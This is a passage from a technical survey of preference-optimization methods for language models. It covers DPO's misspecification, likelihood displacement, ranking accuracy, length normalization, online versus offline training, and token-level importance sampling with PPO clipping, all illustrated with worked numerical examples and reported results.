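Good coverage is still not enough, because no language model can represent every distribution over responses. Changing a parameter to make one response likelier also changes the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that under this restriction DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express as some r_θ, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited. Like a reward model that cannot match the preferences, DPO finds the closest fit in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. The weights matter only when the true reward lies outside the set, in which case the projection fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest.

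Their example has one prompt and three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time, for an expected reward of 2. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2, which has the highest reward, less likely.

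Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true reward difference is 1, and the implied difference is β · log(e^θ/1) = βθ, so DPO sets θ to 1/β. With β = 10, θ rises to about 0.1. The probability of response 2, the best response, falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, that of response 1 rises to 36.7%, and the expected reward falls to about 1.97. DPO has correctly learned that response 1 beats response 3, but this policy can only raise the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 by also lowering the probability of response 2.

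The stated objective has its optimum on the other side of zero. For small changes, the expected reward changes by −θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3, so the objective changes by −θ/3 − 10θ²/3, which is greatest at θ = −0.05. The mix of comparisons determines how close DPO comes to this value:

| Pairs that annotators compare | θ after DPO, β = 10 | Expected reward | Stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|
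| Only 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| (Optimum of the stated objective) | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

When annotators compare only responses 2 and 3, the expected reward rises, but the policy moves so far that the penalty outweighs the gain. Independent sampling from this reference policy would produce equal numbers of all three pairs, and with that mix DPO comes close to the right answer. The parameter moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons between responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. The failure therefore requires both a restricted policy and a skewed set of pairs.

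The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues applies to large β, where the policy stays near its starting point, but the result in the example gets worse at the small values common in practice. With β = 0.1 and comparisons of responses 1 and 3 only, θ rises to 10, and the policy produces response 1 almost every time, for a reward of 2. Maximizing the stated objective would put nearly all the probability on response 2, for a reward of almost 3.

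Reinforcement learning avoids the problem here because it estimates the reward and chooses the policy in separate steps. A flexible reward model recovers the rewards 2, 3 and 1 from any mix of comparisons that links the three responses, and reinforcement learning then finds the best restricted policy for those rewards. This advantage depends on the reward model being accurate. A real reward model is also a finite network, so it may not fit the rewards exactly, and if annotators never compared response 2 with anything, the data would not determine its score.

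### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ to the implied reward of each response in the training data. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. To stop them from absorbing the useful part as well, the method requires that they have no effect on the policy gradient at the reference policy:

E[δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0, for y drawn from π_ref.

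In the example, the gradients of the log-probabilities are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. Their reward difference of −1 must then come from the policy, so 2βθ = −1 and θ = −0.05. The offsets 2.5, 2.5 and 1 account for the rest of the rewards. The solution no longer depends on how often each pair was compared, as long as the comparisons link all three responses.

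Software cannot impose the condition over all of a language model's possible responses, so AuxDPO penalizes violations on the responses in each batch. A model has far more parameters than a batch has responses, so the gradients of those responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation by Gopalan and colleagues keeps the offsets away from zero by normalizing them or setting a minimum size. The theorem about the ideal method therefore does not directly apply to this implementation.

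The computed method nevertheless did well in the paper's tests. Before preference training, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the general instruction-following set, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs were made from MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 46.6% with DPO and about 52% with AuxDPO. On the biology questions, DPO with UltraFeedback lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 52.4%, while AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%.

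In further runs on smaller models, where only the last block of the network or a small adapter was trained, AuxDPO again clearly outperformed DPO. This fits the theory, since a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards. But the experiments measured accuracy, and none included a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the optimum of the stated objective.

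### A reference policy that disfavours the preferred response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation conceals another assumption, namely that π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for π* implies

log(π*(y⁺)/π*(y⁻)) = log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) + (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β.

If the reference policy disfavours y⁺ strongly enough, the sum is negative and π* still favours y⁻. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and reinforcement learning optimize fundamentally different objectives in that case.

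The stated objective and the DPO loss have the same optimum in a small example with two responses. Suppose π_ref produces the preferred response 1% of the time, and annotators choose it in 73.1% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, maximizing the stated objective multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e, which raises its probability to 2.7%. Minimizing the DPO loss makes the implied reward difference 1, which requires the same multiplication, so both policies still produce the dispreferred response 97.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, both would produce the preferred response 99.6% of the time.

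The derivation doesn't require π* to favour y⁺, because the substitution involves only the change relative to π_ref. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues agree that the substitution holds regardless of the sign, and they derive the same log-odds for DPO's optimum as for π*. To prove that the objectives differ, they shift some of π*'s probability from y⁻ to y⁺ and show that the DPO loss falls, but they include only labels that favour y⁺. In the example, increasing the implied difference from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.31 to 0.13. When the labels from the 26.9% of annotators who choose the other response are included, the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66. If every label favoured y⁺, the same shift would lower the loss for any reference policy, including one that already preferred y⁺.

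Yang and colleagues show that the stated objective itself can leave a bad ranking in place when β is large or the reward difference is small. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found this in 45.5% of preference pairs. That figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the log-odds under π_ref compare whole responses, and every additional token lowers a response's probability, so a good long answer can rank below a poor short one just because it is longer. Second, the average reward term (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β was only 0.20, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose the better of two such responses 50.5% of the time. The scores are therefore probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, and rescaling them would change the 45.5% figure.

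Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the objective that favours y⁺ over y⁻ regardless of the reference policy. To test it, they deliberately made poor reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges answers to instructions, DPO won 15–17% of comparisons and CPO won 24–28%, after a correction for length. The added term evidently helps when the reference policy is poor. These tests also lack a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they provide no evidence that DPO misses the optimum of the original objective.

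### Labels that all point one way

A typical preference dataset labels each pair only once, so its labels are one-sided. For such a pair, the loss is −log σ(r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻)), which keeps falling as the difference between the implied rewards grows and never reaches a minimum. A flexible policy can therefore increase that difference without limit.

The KL penalty does not prevent extreme changes in probability, because β only sets how large a change corresponds to a given implied reward. To bring a pair's loss down to 0.01, the difference in implied reward must reach 4.6. With β = 0.1, the odds between the two responses must then change by a factor of e^46, or about 10^20. According to Yang and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues showed in 2024 that this often produces degenerate policies in which even the preferred responses have almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends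 only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so both can fall (an effect known as likelihood displacement).

An unrestricted reward model trained on the same labels would diverge too, but developers can stop its training while the scores are still moderate. Reinforcement learning then balances those finite scores against an explicit penalty. DPO has no such intermediate stage, so how far it diverges depends on the length of training and the limits of the network.

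Identity preference optimization (IPO) removes the divergence by changing the loss. In Raheja and Pochhi's form, it minimizes (r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻) − 1)², so the optimal implied reward difference for a one-sided pair is 1. But IPO does not recover Bradley–Terry rewards. If people prefer one response with probability p, the optimal implied difference is 2p − 1 instead of the log-odds. For p = 0.731, this is 0.46, while the true reward difference is 1. IPO therefore has a different optimum from the stated objective with the Bradley–Terry reward.

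### Offline and online training

Early experiments favoured DPO. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with DPO to summarize forum posts, and its summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO. They also trained a small model to write positive film reviews, a task where a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since the two methods have the same optimum in theory, this suggests that PPO fell well short of it.

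Later comparisons have mostly reached the opposite conclusion. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that recent work often finds online training, which draws new responses from the current policy, better than offline training on fixed pairs, though it still defends research on offline methods. Many such comparisons change the loss and the data together. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied them separately. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and changed how often the model that generates responses received the latest parameters. A program checked the mathematics answers, and one reward model scored all other responses.

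| Training method | Steps between refreshes of the generating model | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, and that offline DPO did much worse than both. They attribute the deficit to the offline data rather than to the DPO loss. The model generating the training data did not need constant refreshing, since semi-online DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 with a refresh only every 100 steps. The ranking of the online methods is less certain. GRPO led online DPO on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4 when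 the judge was GPT-4o instead of an older GPT-4 model.

The gradients help to explain why the source of the pairs matters so much. Draw two responses y and y′ independently from the current policy, and write Δr for their true reward difference and Δr_θ for the implied one. Because the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero, the gradient of the stated objective equals

∇J = ½ · E[(Δr − Δr_θ) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))].

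If annotators label the same pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model, DPO updates the policy in the direction

−∇L = β · E[(σ(Δr) − σ(Δr_θ)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))].

The two formulas differ only by a constant factor and the logistic function, which compresses large differences. Offline DPO uses the second formula but averages over a fixed collection of pairs, so it can heavily weight comparisons that hardly affect the current policy's reward. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, DPO on pairs of responses 1 and 3 converges on response 1, whereas DPO on pairs drawn from the current policy converges on response 2, as optimizing the stated objective does.

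This near-agreement requires labels that vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Lanchantin and colleagues instead always marked the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, or paired a correct mathematics answer with an incorrect one. Such labels replace σ(Δr) with 1, so the implied differences have no finite target even in online training. Some runs also updated the reference policy along with the generating model, which changes the objective. The benchmark scores are good evidence that fresh pairs produce more capable models, but they don't establish that online DPO reaches π*. Some of online training's advantage may also come from the additional reward model scores it obtains throughout training.

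An experiment with image generators helps separate the effect of data quality from the effect of how well the data match the policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on a fixed set of human comparisons and on pairs that the model generated during training. The fixed set's preferred images were generally better, and plain imitation of preferred images worked better with that set. But DPO did better with the model's own pairs on all five automatic measures, winning 60–83% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 57–73% when trained on the fixed set. The paper attributes this to the new pairs' closer match to the current policy's distribution.

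A better offline loss is unlikely to remove the disadvantage entirely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons that any offline method needs if all its responses come from the starting policy. In the worst case, the increase in that number due to poor coverage is exponentially larger than for DPO with fresh samples, whose coverage improves as the policy does.

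The same loss can thus produce very different models, which limits what comparing formulas can establish. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents an algorithm that sorts 33 preference methods by the algebra of their losses. It places ten in one class, including DPO, several online methods and Nash-MD, even though Nash-MD aims at an equilibrium that a single reward score may not be able to describe. The algorithm labels reinforcement learning with PPO "irreducible" only because PPO weights single responses and has no pairwise loss to compare, so the label does not imply a different optimum.

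*Large Language Model Post-Training* points out that fresh pairs from online training expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons can hide, but that they contain only responses the current policy produces. If the policy almost never produces a good response, online DPO can rarely compare it with another response, and reinforcement learning can rarely reward it.

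## Why can the loss fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely?

The DPO loss depends on the trained policy only through the difference log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), so the loss still decreases when both terms fall, as long as the second falls further. The probability that the two responses lose must go to responses that appear in neither column of the dataset. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

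The preferred responses can become much less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a small model, GPT-2 Medium, on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. A drop of 61.1 makes a response about 10^26 times less likely. The average for the rejected responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6, which lowers the loss.

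### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The policy initially produces A and B with probability 0.40 each and C with probability 0.20, and the data contain one pair, in which A is preferred to B. Each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, so A's probability could only rise.

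In a language model, the scores share parameters. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of h with that token's own vector. Suppose h has two entries and the vectors are (2, 1) for A, (3, 0) for B and (−2, 0) for C, so A and B are similar and C points the other way. If training adjusts only h, it moves h in the direction of A's vector minus B's, which is (−1, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to h lowers A's score by 1, lowers B's by 3 and raises C's by 2.

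| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Separate scores, odds of A to B at 4:1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Shared features, odds at 4:1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Shared features, odds at 16:1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The second and third policies have the same loss, although one usually gives the preferred answer and the other usually gives an answer that appears in no comparison. Further training lowers the loss again and reduces the probability of A to nearly zero.

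### Which answers gain, and which pairs cause it

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by training on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. These runs show that displacement requires none of them, since it also occurred in models without that fine-tuning.

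In their analysis, the preferred token loses more probability when its vector resembles the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. Token vectors partly encode meaning, so in the three-response example, subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels much of what the two have in common. The remaining direction may match "Yes" better than "No".

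The same effect weakened safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request from the model itself, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out requests. The models were not being trained to be more helpful at the expense of caution, so the usual trade-off between the two cannot explain the result.

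To find the responsible pairs, the researchers derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. Let S⁺ be the sum of the vectors h over the tokens of the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

Models were trained on groups of 512 pairs whose scores differed from group to group. The higher the group's score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses. In the refusal experiment, pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score high, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

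### Repairs

Later studies confirmed displacement in other settings. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO training in models that process images and text, and found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then declined steadily.

Discarding 95% of the data is wasteful. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods and train on them without differentiating a loss. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. It therefore tests the two likelihoods separately, whereas the DPO loss falls whenever the gap between them widens.

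Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected response's implied reward by a factor f between 0 and 1, which weakens the pressure to lower that response's probability. They point out that UltraFeedback contains pairs that are nearly or exactly identical, such as "Female." preferred to "Female." For an identical pair, the ordinary loss is constant, so the model learns nothing from it, while training on the shifted loss raises the response's probability.

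Their theorem compares one training step under each loss. To first order, the preferred response's log-probability gains (1 − f) times a quantity that is positive when the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions. With a Llama 3-8B model on UltraFeedback test pairs, this quantity was positive for 71% of pairs, and a second quantity, which governs the change in the reward gap, was negative for 82%. The method therefore trades some of the reward gap for a higher probability of the preferred response, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1. In the three-response example, when the shared-feature policy has reached odds of 4:1, ordinary DPO lowers A's probability further, and any f below about 0.81 would raise it. Keeping f close to 1 can therefore fail to reverse a displacement that is well under way.

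Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the derivation of the loss. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a defective objective, whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. At that objective's optimum, a response y in the dataset satisfies

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = (r(x, y) − r_out)/β − 1,

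where r_out is the highest reward of any response outside the dataset. Subtracting this equation for two responses gives the same difference of log-ratios as the stated objective, which is why the loss cannot tell the two apart. If some unseen response is at least as good as y, which is likely when the data hold two responses per prompt, the right side is at most −1. The probability of y, preferred or not, then falls to 37% of its starting value or less. The proof concerns what the loss permits, and says nothing about where gradient descent will go.

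SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, divides each response's log-ratio by π/π_ref, so the log-ratio of a response that has lost half its probability counts double. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with each method to summarize forum posts, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's. DPO won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO won 50.8% and 51.0%, so it prevented the decline but barely improved the model. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

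A more direct repair penalizes any change in the pair's total probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty, computed from length-adjusted probabilities. In the three-response example, a policy with odds of 4:1 and an unchanged total would produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 21.7% with DPO and 25.0% with the penalty. DPO lowered the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.3 points, while the penalized version raised it by 3.0. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, a loss described below, gave mixed results. Adding a term that imitates the preferred responses did much worse in this paper, with a win rate of 4.1%, although Razin and colleagues had found that such a term stopped the fall in refusals.

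### Higher odds are not yet a preference

Even without displacement, a policy can achieve a low DPO loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability, because DPO rewards only a rise in the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of pairs where those odds rise, counting ties as half, and show that the DPO loss is a sound surrogate for it. They also warn that a policy can have the best possible score while both responses become less likely, or while the rejected one remains more likely than the preferred one.

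Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured something more demanding. Their ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most

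−log σ(βc).

The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. With β = 0.1, correcting the ranking of a pair with a reference error of c = 10 requires a loss below 0.31, and an error of 50 requires a loss below 0.007. The log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by tens of units, so a fairly low average loss may leave many rankings unchanged.

When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum. Further training would have corrected more, but the model was by then overfitting. Four public models, trained by DPO or other preference methods, ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly on one validation set. The researchers calculated that perfect optimization would have reached 93–99% for typical values of β.

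Part of this shortfall comes from length, because annotators often prefer the longer response, which is usually the less probable one. When each response's log-probability was divided by its number of tokens, the same models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly, still close to chance. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found the same mismatch in DPO's training data, where almost half of the pairs that the implied reward ordered correctly were in the wrong order by average log-probability.

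A correct ranking does not guarantee a good answer either. The policy in the third row of the table ranks A above B but answers C 76% of the time. During the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and the win rate of generated answers rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. This result supports Chen, Malladi and colleagues, who do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

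### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Consider a short response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and a long one of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.7.

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −6.9 | −14.3 |
| Averaged log-probability | −0.69 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the whole response | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 1.6 million |

The short response has the higher sum, although the long one has the higher average. The sum determines how often the policy produces each response, so it produces the short one about 1,500 times as often as the long one.

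DPO sums token log-probabilities, but it subtracts the reference policy's sum, so both responses start with an implied reward of zero whatever their length. Length affects the reward as soon as the policy changes. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the summed log-ratio is 0.1 for the short, 10-token response and 0.4 for the long, 40-token one. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a recent small model, gives this effect of length as the reason for training with the average log-ratio, which would be 0.01 for both. It sets β to 5, which for a 100-token response corresponds to a β of 0.05 on the sum.

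The correction also moves the optimum. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is fully flexible. The length-averaged loss then leads to

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (r(x, y) − c)/β),

where |y| is the number of tokens and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. This is not the π* of the stated objective, because length now multiplies the effect of the reward. With β = 5, a reward 0.1 above c multiplies the probability of a 100-token response by 7.4 and that of a 400-token response by about 3,000.

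SimPO goes further and drops the reference policy. Its reward is (β/|y|) · log π(y|x), and its loss is

−log σ((β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ),

where the margin γ is a lead that the preferred response must have. The loss therefore rewards a high typical probability per token, 0.5 for the short response and 0.7 for the long one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it is 0.87 if people preferred the long response and 1.84 if they preferred the short one. SimPO thus credits the policy with favouring the long response even though it hardly ever produces it. Each token of the short response also receives four times the weight of a token in the long one.

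Meng and colleagues defend using the average log-probability on the grounds that it guides generation. This is true of search procedures that rank candidate texts by that average, but ordinary sampling follows the product of the token probabilities. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), a paper on training route-planning policies, notes that a length-adjusted score is not the log-probability of any normalized distribution. In the example, the two per-token figures alone add up to 1.2, while the probabilities of all possible answers must total 1.

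Averaging worked well in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% against 15.1% for DPO starting from a Mistral 7B base model, and 44.7% against 40.3% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without averaging, SimPO's Mistral score dropped to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive text. With no reference policy to offset length, a long preferred response starts with a much lower score than a shorter rejected one, and training has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to compensate. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's answers were no longer than SimPO's, so this correlation doesn't determine how long a model's answers are.

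SimPO does not rule out displacement, because its loss also depends only on a difference. As Meng and colleagues increased γ, the preferred responses became less likely, and answer quality first improved and then deteriorated.

### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the preferred response's probability does no harm if equally good responses become more likely. In one of the single-token experiments, Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The tokens that gained the most probability were lowercase "yes" and versions of the word with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign and suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a record of improving models.

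The exact text of a long answer in the dataset has a negligible probability to begin with, and many rewordings of it would satisfy a user. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in the preferred answer's log-probability. With DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. That drop alone makes the exact response about 22,000 times less likely, but the model can still write much the same answer by choosing a different word at that point.

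Lower likelihood can even accompany better results. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with lower likelihoods for the training responses gave more varied answers, which was associated with higher win rates early in training. Models with higher likelihoods were better at recalling facts. When a question has one correct answer, there are few good alternatives to which the lost probability can move. The same is true when the model should refuse a request, because most other possible responses comply with it.

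## What changes when a reward for a whole answer is optimized token by token?

DPO compares whole responses, but most reinforcement learning methods for language models build their loss from single tokens. The reward still belongs to the whole response. Splitting this reward over the tokens costs nothing as long as the policy that training updates is exactly the policy that wrote the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

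r(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ r(y) · ∇log π(y_t),

where π(y_t) is short for the probability of token t given the prompt and the tokens before it. Giving every token the full reward therefore reproduces the policy gradient. The approximation enters when the two policies differ, and in current training systems they nearly always do.

### From a product of ratios to a sum

Let μ be the policy that generated the responses and π the policy that training updates. Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward of responses from π. Importance sampling rewrites it as an average over responses from μ:

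E_π[r(y)] = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y)) · r(y)].

The importance ratio π(y)/μ(y) gives more weight to responses that π would produce more often than μ did. For a long response, this ratio is the product of thousands of token ratios and can be extremely large or small, so a handful of responses would dominate any average over samples.

Alibaba's Qwen team derives the usual token-level loss as an approximation to this expression. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t and expand the product:

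π(y)/μ(y) = (1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T.

If every δ_t is small, products of two or more of them are smaller still, and the approximation drops them. Putting the sum into the objective and differentiating gives

E_μ[Σ (π(y_t)/μ(y_t)) · r(y) · ∇log π(y_t)].

The exact gradient has the same form, except that the ratio of the whole response replaces each token's own ratio. The two gradients agree when π equals μ and drift apart as the policies do. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the exact ratio and its approximation compare as follows:

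| Deviations δ_t | Exact ratio | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.0001 for every token | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| +0.01 for every token | about 21,000 | 11 |
| +0.01 for 516 tokens, −0.01 for 484 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| +0.1 for 516 tokens, −0.1 for 484 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| +0.1 for 484 tokens, −0.1 for 516 | 0.0003 | −2.2 |

The enormous error in the second row occurs only if all the deviations have the same sign. Real deviations have mixed signs, because at every position the ratio averages exactly 1 over tokens drawn from μ. If the signs are random, deviations of 0.01 largely cancel, and the approximation is usually accurate to within about 5%. Deviations of 0.1 are too large even with random signs, and the approximation can turn negative, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. Training also tends to raise the probabilities of the tokens in a well-rewarded response, so if the software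 uses that response again, more of its deviations are positive and they cancel less well.

### Error bounds for long responses

Qi, Zhou and colleagues give the error in closed form. The true gain in expected reward is the gain that the surrogate predicts minus

E_μ[r(y) · Σ δ_t · (1 − (1 + δ_{t+1})…(1 + δ_T))].

Each token's deviation is multiplied by the relative change in the probability of everything that follows it. The last token contributes nothing because nothing follows it, while an early token in a long response can contribute a lot.

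They bound this error using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' next-token probabilities. One bound, for rewards of at most 1, is 2T(T − 1) times the square of the largest such distance at any position. The other is 4 times the distance summed over all positions of an average response, and it grows only in proportion to length.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers responses of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any position. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677. The paper's own tighter bounds, which require further assumptions about the divergence over whole responses, are 8.2 and 4.1, still above the largest possible reward. Another of its bounds is (4/3) · T^(3/2) times the largest KL divergence at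 any position, where T is the number of tokens. At 4,096 tokens, this bound is below 1 only if that divergence is under about 0.000003. These are worst-case bounds and the actual error may be much smaller, but they do not guarantee that an update on such long responses raises the expected reward.

Li and colleagues argue that every useful bound depends on the largest divergence at any single position, which a limit on the average cannot control. A context that arises once in a million responses can have a large divergence yet hardly affect the average. The second bound from Qi, Zhou and colleagues is an exception because it uses only the average, but it stays below 1 for 4,096 tokens only if the average distance per token is under 0.00006.

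Li and colleagues propose discarding the entire response if the divergence exceeds a threshold at any position. Discarding only the tokens at those positions would change the gradient but leave the two policies as far apart as before. However, software can check the divergence only in contexts that occur in the sampled responses, while the bounds use its maximum over all contexts.

### What PPO clipping does to the objective

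A trust region is a neighbourhood of the old policy in which the surrogate is accurate enough to follow. PPO approximates one by clipping. If ρ_t is a token's importance ratio and A is the advantage of its response, PPO maximizes the sum over tokens of

min(ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearer end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose old probability was 0.5. If its response did better than average, the term stops growing once the token's probability passes 0.6, and its gradient is zero from there on. If the response did worse than average, the gradient vanishes below 0.4.

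Clipping thus flattens the objective in the direction the policy has already moved far enough, but it does not pull the policy back. Because tokens share the same parameters, updates on other tokens can push a clipped ratio further out. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 if the probabilities are exact, so clipping has no effect.

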